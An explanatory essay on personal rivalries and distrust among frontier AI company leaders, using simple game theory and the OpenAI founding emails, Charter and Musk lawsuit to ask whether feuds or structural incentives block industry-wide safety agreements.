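# Personal distrust and founding rivalries among the leaders of frontier AI companies

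## The leaders, their companies and what trust does in an agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of their leaders used to work together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google's DeepMind. Some OpenAI staff later left to start Anthropic, and Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, started xAI. Lawsuits, staff poaching and many public insults followed.

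These same companies are under pressure to reach agreements. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each called on the industry to slow down or accept common limits, which neither company can bring about alone. If no agreement is reached, the feuds could be the reason. That explanation rests on personal distrust, which is a leader's belief, drawn from past dealings, that a particular rival will deceive or break a promise. A structural explanation rests on money, law, politics or the difficulty of checking compliance, and would hold whoever the leaders were. A failed agreement looks much the same from outside under either explanation, so telling them apart requires some idea of what trust does in an agreement and who is supposed to do the trusting.

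### Who the leaders are

Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and Greg Brockman its president. Brockman left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe in 2015 and then co-founded OpenAI, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was OpenAI's chief scientist before he left and founded Safe Superintelligence (superintelligence is AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks). Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives the company's reported valuation as $32 billion.

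Elon Musk also co-founded OpenAI. He is chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* noted in November 2026, and his xAI has merged into SpaceX and become SpaceXAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has also had to consider public shareholders since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

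Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google and still leads it. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, formerly Facebook. Alexandr Wang leads its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg is the only one of these leaders who never co-founded anything with any of the others, so he had no partnership with them to break.

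| Company | Founded | Founders (among others) | What they had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | Mark Zuckerberg | No AI company |
| DeepMind, now Google DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis | No rival in this table |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever | Brockman left Stripe, Sutskever left Google |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei | OpenAI |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | OpenAI |
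| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer | OpenAI |

Four of the seven companies came out of OpenAI, but it is harder to establish how much distrust came with them. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) writes that Amodei "deeply distrusts" Altman, and that countless former colleagues complain of Altman telling different people different things. He is summarizing another journalist's book, Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, along with Roose's interviews. He does not name the colleagues or include a reply from Altman. He also criticizes Amodei, whose worry about catastrophe he calls obsessive. His account is decent evidence of how one side sees the other, but poor evidence that Altman would break a pact.

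### What the companies could agree on

"Cooperation" covers at least four things in this industry, and they ask for very different amounts of trust.

The mildest kind of agreement is to share safety information. A lab that finds its model misbehaving in a new way, or discovers that attackers have found a way in, tells the others. A company that shares and gets nothing back has usually not lost much.

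Common testing standards require more, because tests take time and a company that skips them can release sooner. Altman and Brockman proposed a starting point for shared standards on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), part of their case was that OpenAI is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the nuclear industry inspects its own plants and shares good practice, with Responsible Care, a scheme of the American chemical industry. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, which the paper suggests may be because a government regulator can monitor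 it and impose real sanctions. That explanation does not depend on good personal relations among the people who run power stations.

The companies might all take a joint stand towards a government, such as refusing the same demand or backing the same law. This kind of agreement is different because the government itself can tempt a company to break ranks by rewarding it.

Mutual slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, by one company or several together. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. This is the most exposed of the four positions, because a lab that slows down alone can lose its place. WPXI reported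 Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from colluding against their customers, may also be an obstacle to a promise to hold products back.

### The trust threshold

Some simple game theory makes the role of trust exact. Imagine one lab deciding whether to keep a pact with several others. Four payoffs matter to it:

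- a, if everybody cooperates, this lab included;
- b, if this lab defects while all the others cooperate;
- c, if this lab cooperates and somebody else defects;
- d, if this lab defects and so does somebody else.

Let p be the lab's own estimate of the chance that all the others will cooperate. On average, cooperating is worth pa + (1 − p)c and defecting is worth pb + (1 − p)d. Provided that a is larger than b and d is larger than c, cooperating pays when

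p ≥ (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

The fraction on the right is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the others' cooperation at which cooperating is worth the risk. The difference d − c is what the lab loses by keeping its word when somebody else does not, and a − b is what it loses by breaking a pact that everybody else is keeping. The lab needs more trust as the first loss grows and less as the second grows.

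If a = 10, b = 8, d = 4 and c = 0, the threshold is 4/(2 + 4), or about 0.67. These values are invented, but their order matters. A threshold of 0.67 is not very hard to meet with a single partner.

But each of the five frontier labs has four rivals. Suppose a lab gives each rival a 0.9 chance of cooperating. If the four decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is slightly too low for the pact to hold. The pact fails in this example without any feud, because it needs all four fairly reliable partners to cooperate.

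With a feud added, the lab still gives three of its rivals 0.9 but gives the fourth, whose leader it thinks is a liar, only 0.5. The chance that all four hold drops to 0.36, and the pact isn't close any more. Even if the lab were certain of the other three, the chance would rise only to 0.5, which is still not enough for the pact.

Finally, if the pact includes a penalty that cancels a lone defector's entire gain, b falls from 8 to 0 and the threshold falls to 4/(10 + 4), or 0.29. The pact now goes through with the distrusted rival still in it, even though trust in that rival hasn't changed.

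| Situation | Chance that all four rivals cooperate | Threshold | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for each rival | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6.56 | 6.62 |
| 0.5 for one rival, 0.9 for the rest | 0.36 | 0.67 | 3.65 | 5.46 |
| The same, with a penalty for a lone breach | 0.36 | 0.29 | 3.65 | 2.54 |

In that last step, the lab itself would pay the penalty, which makes its own cheating unattractive. In practice the same penalty would presumably threaten its rivals too, giving the lab grounds to raise its estimate of p. The example leaves p at 0.36, so if anything it understates the effect of a penalty. It also keeps d at 4, on the assumption that nobody collects fines once the pact has collapsed.

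The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Multiplying the four figures only makes sense if each rival's choice is unrelated to the others', and these companies watch each other closely, raise money from overlapping investors and face the same regulators. They might well all cooperate or all defect. In that case, the chance that four rivals at 0.9 each all cooperate could be as high as 0.9, well above the threshold. (If one rival's cooperation made the others' less likely, it could be as low as 0.6.) So the near miss in the first row depends on independence, but the failure in the second row doesn't, because four companies can't all cooperate more often than the least reliable of them does. With one rival at 0.5, the chance can't exceed 0.5, however the companies' choices are related.

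The best argument for taking the feuds seriously is that in a pact that needs every member, one leader's low opinion of one rival can be enough to make it fail. The argument is fairly fragile, because it depends on the pact having no penalties and on any member's defection doing as much damage as the strongest member's.

### Trust and incentives

Askell and colleagues worked out the two-company version of this argument while all three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, two years before Anthropic existed. They worried that a company in a race could speed up by spending less on safety, which would push its competitors to do the same, until all of them were building riskier systems and none had gained on the others. They list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, which they define only as greater confidence that others will cooperate. The other four are about payoffs: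 a large shared gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats alone, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats.

They find it useful to separate trust from these incentives, but warn that the two affect each other. Better incentives make a rival more likely to cooperate, which is a reason to trust it more. A company that visibly loses trust in another also gives the other a reason to lose trust in return. They therefore see some strategic value in forgiveness, because it can keep a misread signal from starting a cycle of distrust.

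This notion of trust leaves out the reasons behind it, though. A lab's chief executive might put a rival at 0.5 because she once worked for its chief executive and came away thinking him dishonest. Or she might think that anyone in his job, with his investors and his bills for computing power, would cheat half the time. Only the first is personal distrust. The second is a structural judgement about the job, and it would apply equally to his replacement.

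A feud can also do damage without changing p. Askell and colleagues cite earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and others on enmity between competing AI developers, and reason that enmity would make losing the race to that particular company worse. In the example above, this means a lower c. If being overtaken by a stranger is worth 0 to a lab but being overtaken by a hated rival is worth −4, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 8/(2 + 8), or 0.8. VandeHei interprets Amodei as believing he must get there before "the reckless", and finds it unclear whether that means China or Altman. If this interpretation is right, Amodei could think Altman likely to keep a given promise and still be unwilling to risk losing to him.

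Askell and colleagues admit that the model is crude. In practice, cooperation comes in degrees, companies may fall short without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether a company has broken an agreement at all. Personal history seems to me most likely to matter in these unclear cases, because a leader who already thinks a rival is dishonest will tend to interpret an ambiguous act as a breach. Precise terms reduce this risk by leaving less room for interpretation.

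### When no amount of trust is enough

The analysis so far assumes that a is larger than b, meaning that a lab prefers keeping a working pact to cheating on it. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others will and to compete if they won't. Suppose instead that cheating on a working pact is worth 12 to a lab and keeping it is worth 10. Even a lab that is certain its rivals will keep the pact then does better by cheating. The formula gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all cooperated.

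The effect of personal trust depends on whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, Altman and Amodei would each gain by defecting even if they were close friends, so only a change in the payoffs would help. In a trust dilemma, their opinion of each other might determine whether they cooperate.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers the same choice for states, chiefly the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions made by people who want America to race to superintelligence, but argue that both are reasons not to race. The first is that whichever state built it first would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational and put their own survival first. A rival that expects to lose the race has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system strong enough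 to defeat great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Even a system that obeyed its makers would give a handful of people enough power to override democratic government at home. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody race, and should race only if it expects the other to.

They do not claim that this makes restraint automatic. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of what it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. A state that puts survival first would build in that case, unless it had good reason to think that China won't.

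They assign each state a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did, but it is plain from their text that they mean the reverse.) With these payoffs, the trust threshold is 1/(8 + 1), or about 0.11. This is why they think verification, any means of checking compliance without relying on the other side's word, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

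That figure should not be applied to companies. A company that loses a race still exists and may still make money. The winner keeps the profits while much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on other people, so b could well be larger than a for a company even if it is smaller for a state. Askell and colleagues describe a race to cut corners on safety that closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma if it is played only once. They add that companies meet repeatedly, and that the prospect of retaliation can turn a repeated prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. They note that very rapid progress would partly undo this by making the race more like a single round. That caveat looks relevant now, since the evaluation group METR estimated in late 2026, according to WPXI, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

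The leaders' statements suggest a trust dilemma. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI said it would give up on superintelligence if the only way to get it meant people losing control of their future, and said every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. OpenAI may be sincere, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same thing, because saying it requires no sacrifice. An action that would be too damaging for a company that planned to cheat would be better evidence.

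### Three questions for each case

The history of these companies includes many quarrels, most of which provide no evidence about agreements. Three questions help identify the ones that might.

A feud between executives can be blamed for the absence of an agreement only if a specific agreement, with identifiable terms and parties, was possible. Two executives can insult each other for years without blocking anything if there was never a proposal for them to sign.

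The companies may have signed the agreement and kept it, signed it and broken it, or abandoned it. An agreement that held between people who openly disliked each other is also evidence, but it's easy to overlook because successful cooperation isn't very newsworthy.

If strangers in the same jobs, with the same investors, laws and rivals, would probably have failed in the same way, the leaders' feud may explain the tone of a failure but not the failure itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides some rough evidence about how strangers behave. It draws on 43 runs of a tabletop game in which people play governments and AI developers racing towards very powerful systems. Cooperation was hard and usually came only when governments imposed it. Even after players had agreed to slow down, trust was difficult and deception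 common, though the players were acting out roles and had no decade of broken partnerships behind them. This evidence can't settle much, because it rests on the recollections of three facilitators and the game was designed around a race.

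## OpenAI's founding as a counterweight to Google DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which Hassabis had run as an independent start-up for four years. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, puts the price at $500 million, while AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head* gives a range of $400 million to $650 million.

Musk had tried to stop the sale. Late in 2013 he learned that Google and its co-founder Larry Page planned to buy DeepMind, and he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, also tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. Business Insider reports that this attempt never reached DeepMind's board.

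Hassabis had a practical reason to prefer Google that didn't depend on what he thought of Musk as a person. A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which is about Hassabis and DeepMind, explains that he decided mainly on computing power, which Google could credibly promise. Musk's ability to raise enough money looked questionable without the support of the investor Peter Thiel. The reviewer found conflicting accounts of which offer would have left DeepMind more autonomy.

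In 2013, Musk seems to have objected to Google as the buyer rather than to DeepMind itself, since he was trying to buy the company with Hassabis as its head. Within about two years, he was describing DeepMind as a threat to the world.

### Musk, Page and Hassabis

Musk and Page had been close friends, and Musk has said that he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety late into the night. Isaacson describes a quarrel between them at Musk's 2013 birthday celebration. In the extract published as Readly's *The control key* (2023), Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was precious and that people should not let it go out. Page called him a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk agreed that he was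 pro-human.

According to a New York Times account, Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and that the best would win. More than 30 guests were there, and some gathered round to listen. Musk later called the insult "the last straw". Readers quote this account under *OpenAI email archives*, an online compilation of messages from the lawsuit between Musk and Altman and from OpenAI's own posts. The two accounts apparently differ on the date of the quarrel. The date matters because a quarrel in 2013 could explain why Musk tried to keep DeepMind away from Google, while one after the sale could only help to explain OpenAI's founding.

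Both accounts rely on Musk's memory, and a late-night argument about evolution is weak evidence of how Page would have run an AI company. One reader of the emails also thinks Musk was premature in dismissing Page over views Page held when such machines seemed remote, without trying to talk to him again. Still, Musk has been consistent about how Page affected him, and according to AIChief, he testified in 2026 that a conversation with Page inspired him to found OpenAI.

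According to Fortune, the friendship ended later, when Musk recruited Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's founding caused the break, and the two were still friends during their earlier disagreement.

Musk's view of Hassabis is harder to trace to a specific event. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", a phrase he did not explain. In the same message he conceded that DeepMind was making major progress and had the talent to do so. One reader finds the fear strange because Hassabis seems to have ordinary humanist values.

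The unredacted parts of the correspondence contain no account of Hassabis lying to Musk or breaking a promise, so the episode is a poor example of personal distrust. Musk feared what Page or Hassabis would do if they won, and he could have feared it just as much if he had thought them honest. Like enmity between competitors, this fear raises the trust threshold, and better proof that the rival keeps its word would not remove it.

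### The founding emails

Altman, who was then running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, made the first proposal. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn something like start-up pay if the project worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

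The email contains no complaint about Page, Hassabis or anything Google had done. Google was well ahead, and Altman might have written the same sentence about any company in that position.

A month later he explained further that the mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, an approach he called the "distributed version of the future" and considered the safest. He also proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. These five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious, which was an odd design for a project meant to keep a handful of people from controlling AI. Musk agreed to everything.

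By November the founders were drafting their announcement. Brockman hoped they could enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. In his reply, Musk mostly argued for a larger funding figure. He thought the planned $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

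Accounts of DeepMind's reaction to OpenAI's launch on 11 December 2015 come mainly from OpenAI. That morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI the next day to try to kill it. He added that DeepMind was "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a big machine-learning conference. This is hearsay from a competitor in the middle of a recruiting fight. If it is accurate, DeepMind did what most employers would do when a new company tries to hire their staff.

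Hassabis may have stood to lose more than staff. According to the reviewer of Mallaby's book, his own plan for managing the risks of powerful AI depended on the best AI developers. A second well-funded lab hiring from the same small group would presumably have hindered that plan.

OpenAI responded the day after the launch by raising the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asking each member to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. When Brockman asked in February how far to go for new recruits, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Within ten weeks, a project that Brockman had wanted to be neutral was in a bidding war, which can be explained without assumptions about anyone's character.

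### Google in particular, or concentrated power in general

These emails contain evidence of two reasons for founding a rival. One is distrust of a particular company or man. The other is an objection to anyone having sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The strength of the evidence for each reason differs by founder.

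| Date | Writer | Intended reader | What the writer feared | Reason it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Musk | Google building advanced AI first | One company |
| June 2015 | Altman | Musk | AI that does not empower individuals | Concentrated power |
| December 2015 | Musk and Altman | The public, in drafts of the launch announcement | Power in the hands of a few | Concentrated power |
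| February 2016 | Musk | Brockman | A DeepMind victory | One company |
| April 2016 | Musk | An aide, about a New York Times query | Control by any one company or person | Concentrated power |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Musk and Altman | A dictatorship under Hassabis, or under Musk | Both |

Musk named DeepMind as the enemy in private. His general statements about concentrated power come from a draft announcement and from his response to a journalist's question about Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical", so a cynic could read them as meant for the public. That doubt applies less to Altman, who made the general argument to Musk privately in June 2015. Altman was still making it in 2026, when he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was for nobody to have the ring (Euronews, 2026).

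In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating with Musk over a new for-profit company that he wanted to control. They reminded him of his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" and said that they shared it. For the same reason, they said, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* connects this dispute with Altman's later rise to chief executive.

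They knew the email might drive Musk away, and nine minutes later he replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. If they had only wanted to beat DeepMind, they would have had good reason to keep quiet and take his money, so their willingness to risk losing it is evidence that they meant what they wrote. They admitted in the email that they had kept quiet until then, partly because they had been thinking about their own financial return.

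The evidence that Musk acted on principle is weaker. He told his partners that his initial control would change quickly, and he expected the board to eventually have 12 to 16 people. But OpenAI maintains in *The truth Elon left out* that the talks ended because it refused him full control. The reviewer of Mallaby's book notes that Musk has since merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate, and wonders whether his old fear of corporate control was partly a fear of Google.

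People inside OpenAI also disagreed about whether spreading AI widely was safe. Brockman argued in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same capability, they could keep any one bad actor in check. In January, someone whose name is redacted in the published version had written to Musk that giving the technology away could increase the danger. Sutskever made the strongest version of this objection, arguing that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe one.

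Sutskever answered that OpenAI should be open at first and less open later. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup". This changes the principle considerably, because if OpenAI shares only the benefits, it keeps the technology and everyone else has to trust it to pass the benefits on. Hassabis could have asked for the same trust.

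The published emails contain no proposal to DeepMind for common limits or joint control, so there is no identifiable deal that the founders' fear of DeepMind could have blocked. The fear more plausibly helped create another competitor. A rival to Google would probably have emerged even without Musk's quarrel with Page. Altman proposed the project without having quarrelled with anybody at Google, and one reader of the emails suspects that men like Musk would have found some other reason to build AI themselves. But Musk traces his involvement to Page, and his promise to cover the $1 billion gave the project a scale that Altman did not have on his own. Without the quarrel, the rival might have started later or been much smaller.

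### The promise to stop and assist

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In April, Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

In its Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

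Taken literally, this is a remarkable thing for a company to promise. It is also the only passage in OpenAI's founding documents that describes a specific act of cooperation with a rival. Each condition leaves a lot open, though:

- The Charter has no definition of "value-aligned". Seven months earlier, two of OpenAI's founders had agreed that Hassabis might create a dictatorship, and his company was then the likeliest to get close first. OpenAI could have declined to count it.
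- "Safety-conscious" comes with no test either, such as an outside audit or a minimum standard.
- The two-year trigger depends on somebody's estimate of a competitor's chances, when much of the competitor's work may be secret.
- In a close race, OpenAI could always believe that it was about to get there first itself, and then it would owe nobody anything.

The Charter doesn't say who judges any of this, so in practice OpenAI decides. It could have named an outside judge, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they made their revenue-sharing deal depend on AGI in October 2025 and agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify that AGI had been reached. Without such a panel for the Charter, a rival could not count on OpenAI's help, and the promise gave it little reason to expect more cooperation from OpenAI.

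In a March 2019 draft post announcing the company through which it would take investors' money, OpenAI wrote that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if investors received reduced payouts or none. This at least warned investors in advance. Merging might also require OpenAI to give up less than the Charter's wording suggests, because its people would keep a place in the combined project.

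OpenAI has never publicly announced invoking the clause, and whether it still holds is disputed. Euronews reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer step aside, basing this on a new set of principles that did not mention doing so. But omitting a promise from a new document is not the same as withdrawing it. The new document, *Our principles*, commits OpenAI to being transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, so a deliberate repeal should have come with an explanation. The older Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, though by then OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by five core principles, beginning with democratization and empowerment.

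The clause may have some legal support. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a declared public purpose, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, says those agreements require the corporation to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. In September 2026 the group asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to stopping and assisting, and to describe what it had done to prepare. If that reading is correct, OpenAI cannot remove the clause just by writing a newer list of principles. Even so, somebody would have to show that a particular rival met conditions that the Charter doesn't define.

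### What the two labs did together

While OpenAI's founders were worrying about Hassabis, some of their researchers were collaborating with DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in June 2017, had six authors, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Legg had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, so the collaboration involved DeepMind's leadership.

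The paper is about training a system to do something when nobody can write down exactly what they want. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour the person would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of what the systems did.

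This collaboration only required the leaders to let a few employees work on a shared problem and publish the answer, which other labs could then use as well. If DeepMind had pulled out halfway, OpenAI would have lost some months of work but kept its competitive position, so the leaders needed almost no trust in each other to take part.

Some exchange between the two labs happened without a partnership. In an ordinary progress report in July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms for a project of its own.

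Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 as a nonprofit for studying AI's effects and developing good practice. OpenAI joined in 2017. Members had to lend their names, send people to meetings and discuss common problems with competitors, but they did not have to delay a model, open their laboratories to inspection or help whichever company was ahead. Musk was still on OpenAI's board when it joined, and in September of that year his partners wrote to him about a dictatorship under Hassabis.

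## Musk against Altman: the control dispute, xAI and the lawsuits

Musk responded to his partners' September 2017 warning by threatening to withdraw his money. By then OpenAI's founders believed that building AGI would take far more capital than donors would give. A for-profit company could take money from investors, but the founders could not agree on who would control it.

### The split of 2017 and 2018

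The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw, gives the fullest account of these talks. In it, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presides over Musk's main lawsuit against OpenAI, writes that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour adding a for-profit affiliate to the nonprofit. Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that Tesla would pay for the research. She dates this proposal to 2017 in one passage and to February 2018 in another, citing the same exhibit both times. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that Musk proposed to take control in early 2018, either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding OpenAI into Tesla. His three partners rejected the proposal.

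Musk also insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", which is hard to reconcile with a majority stake. In his reply of 20 September, he told his partners either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, saying that otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. This suggests he would accept a charity or a company that he ran, but not a company that the others ran on his donations, so he may have seen no contradiction.

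Altman wrote back the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and sat on OpenAI's board.

Brockman's private notes, which Musk calls a diary, are the most damaging evidence in the dispute. In September he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after a discussion with Sutskever, he wrote that they wanted a "b-corp", a company with a declared public purpose. He felt he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also thought converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

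That comes close to a confession by Brockman. His notes are good evidence of what he wanted in November 2017, but much weaker evidence of what Altman believed when Altman told Musk he was enthusiastic. OpenAI also did not switch within three months, and in January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that it would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers was only deciding whether the case should go to trial, which required her to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

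Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and agreed to keep donating and advising. He had given $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, but after he left he paid only for office space, just under $10 million over three years. His donations totaled about $38 million, far below the $1 billion he had once offered to guarantee. The documents partly support each side's grievance. Musk had received assurances that at least one of his partners privately doubted, and his partners had lost most of the money they were counting on.

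The need for capital would have strained any group of founders. Microsoft and other backers would not put in billions without the prospect of a financial return (Fortune, 2025). In March 2018, after Altman had shared plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. Scott had no feud with Altman, so his reaction suggests that Musk's grievance was not just a product of his temper.

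OpenAI responds that Musk did know. Altman sent him draft terms for the new company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either, though later that March he asked Altman to make clear in public that Musk had no financial interest in the company. But Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", when the cap on their profits was above $250 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit.

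Musk was complaining publicly by September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Two years later he told Altman in a message that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation felt like a "bait and switch". According to *Musk wanted to settle with OpenAI just days before their courtroom showdown* (Gold, 2026), Altman replied, "I agree it feels bad," and then pointed out that Musk had turned down the equity OpenAI offered him.

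### xAI and the pause letter

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He incorporated xAI the same month.

The timing made it easy to suspect Musk. A pause would have hurt OpenAI most, because it had the leading model, while xAI had nothing to pause and could have spent the six months hiring people and buying chips. Signing the letter therefore did not demonstrate good faith, since he would have lost little by signing even if he had planned to cheat. He could have signed because he was frightened of what OpenAI was building, because he wanted time to catch up, or both.

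OpenAI's leaders have generally taken an uncharitable view of Musk's motives, at least in court. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company. That accusation was about the lawsuit, but it could easily be made about the letter too.

Musk maintains that the danger is real and that he has always said so. He testified in 2026 that AGI must be developed safely, and said he had wanted a nonprofit because it removed the profit motive for the people building the technology. The Mendocino Voice (2026) contrasted this with his current development of AGI inside SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. Wanting everyone to slow down is consistent with refusing to do so alone. But the developers never carried out the pause, so Musk never had to show whether xAI would have kept to it.

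Altman had not given up on his relationship with Musk. In February 2023 he asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk in public, and he later did so. The message to Zilis became public in November 2025 because Musk's lawyers put it in the court file.

### From the first complaint to the trial

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024, accusing them of putting profit ahead of the founding agreement. He sued again in federal court in August, and by November that complaint contained 26 claims.

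A *charitable trust* exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it that way. An ordinary gift to a charity, which the charity can spend on any of its work, creates no such duty. Gonzalez Rogers cited the case of a donor who had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on stated conditions. The university took the money but failed to appoint anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI's technology be open source and that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had simply given money to a charity whose aims he liked.

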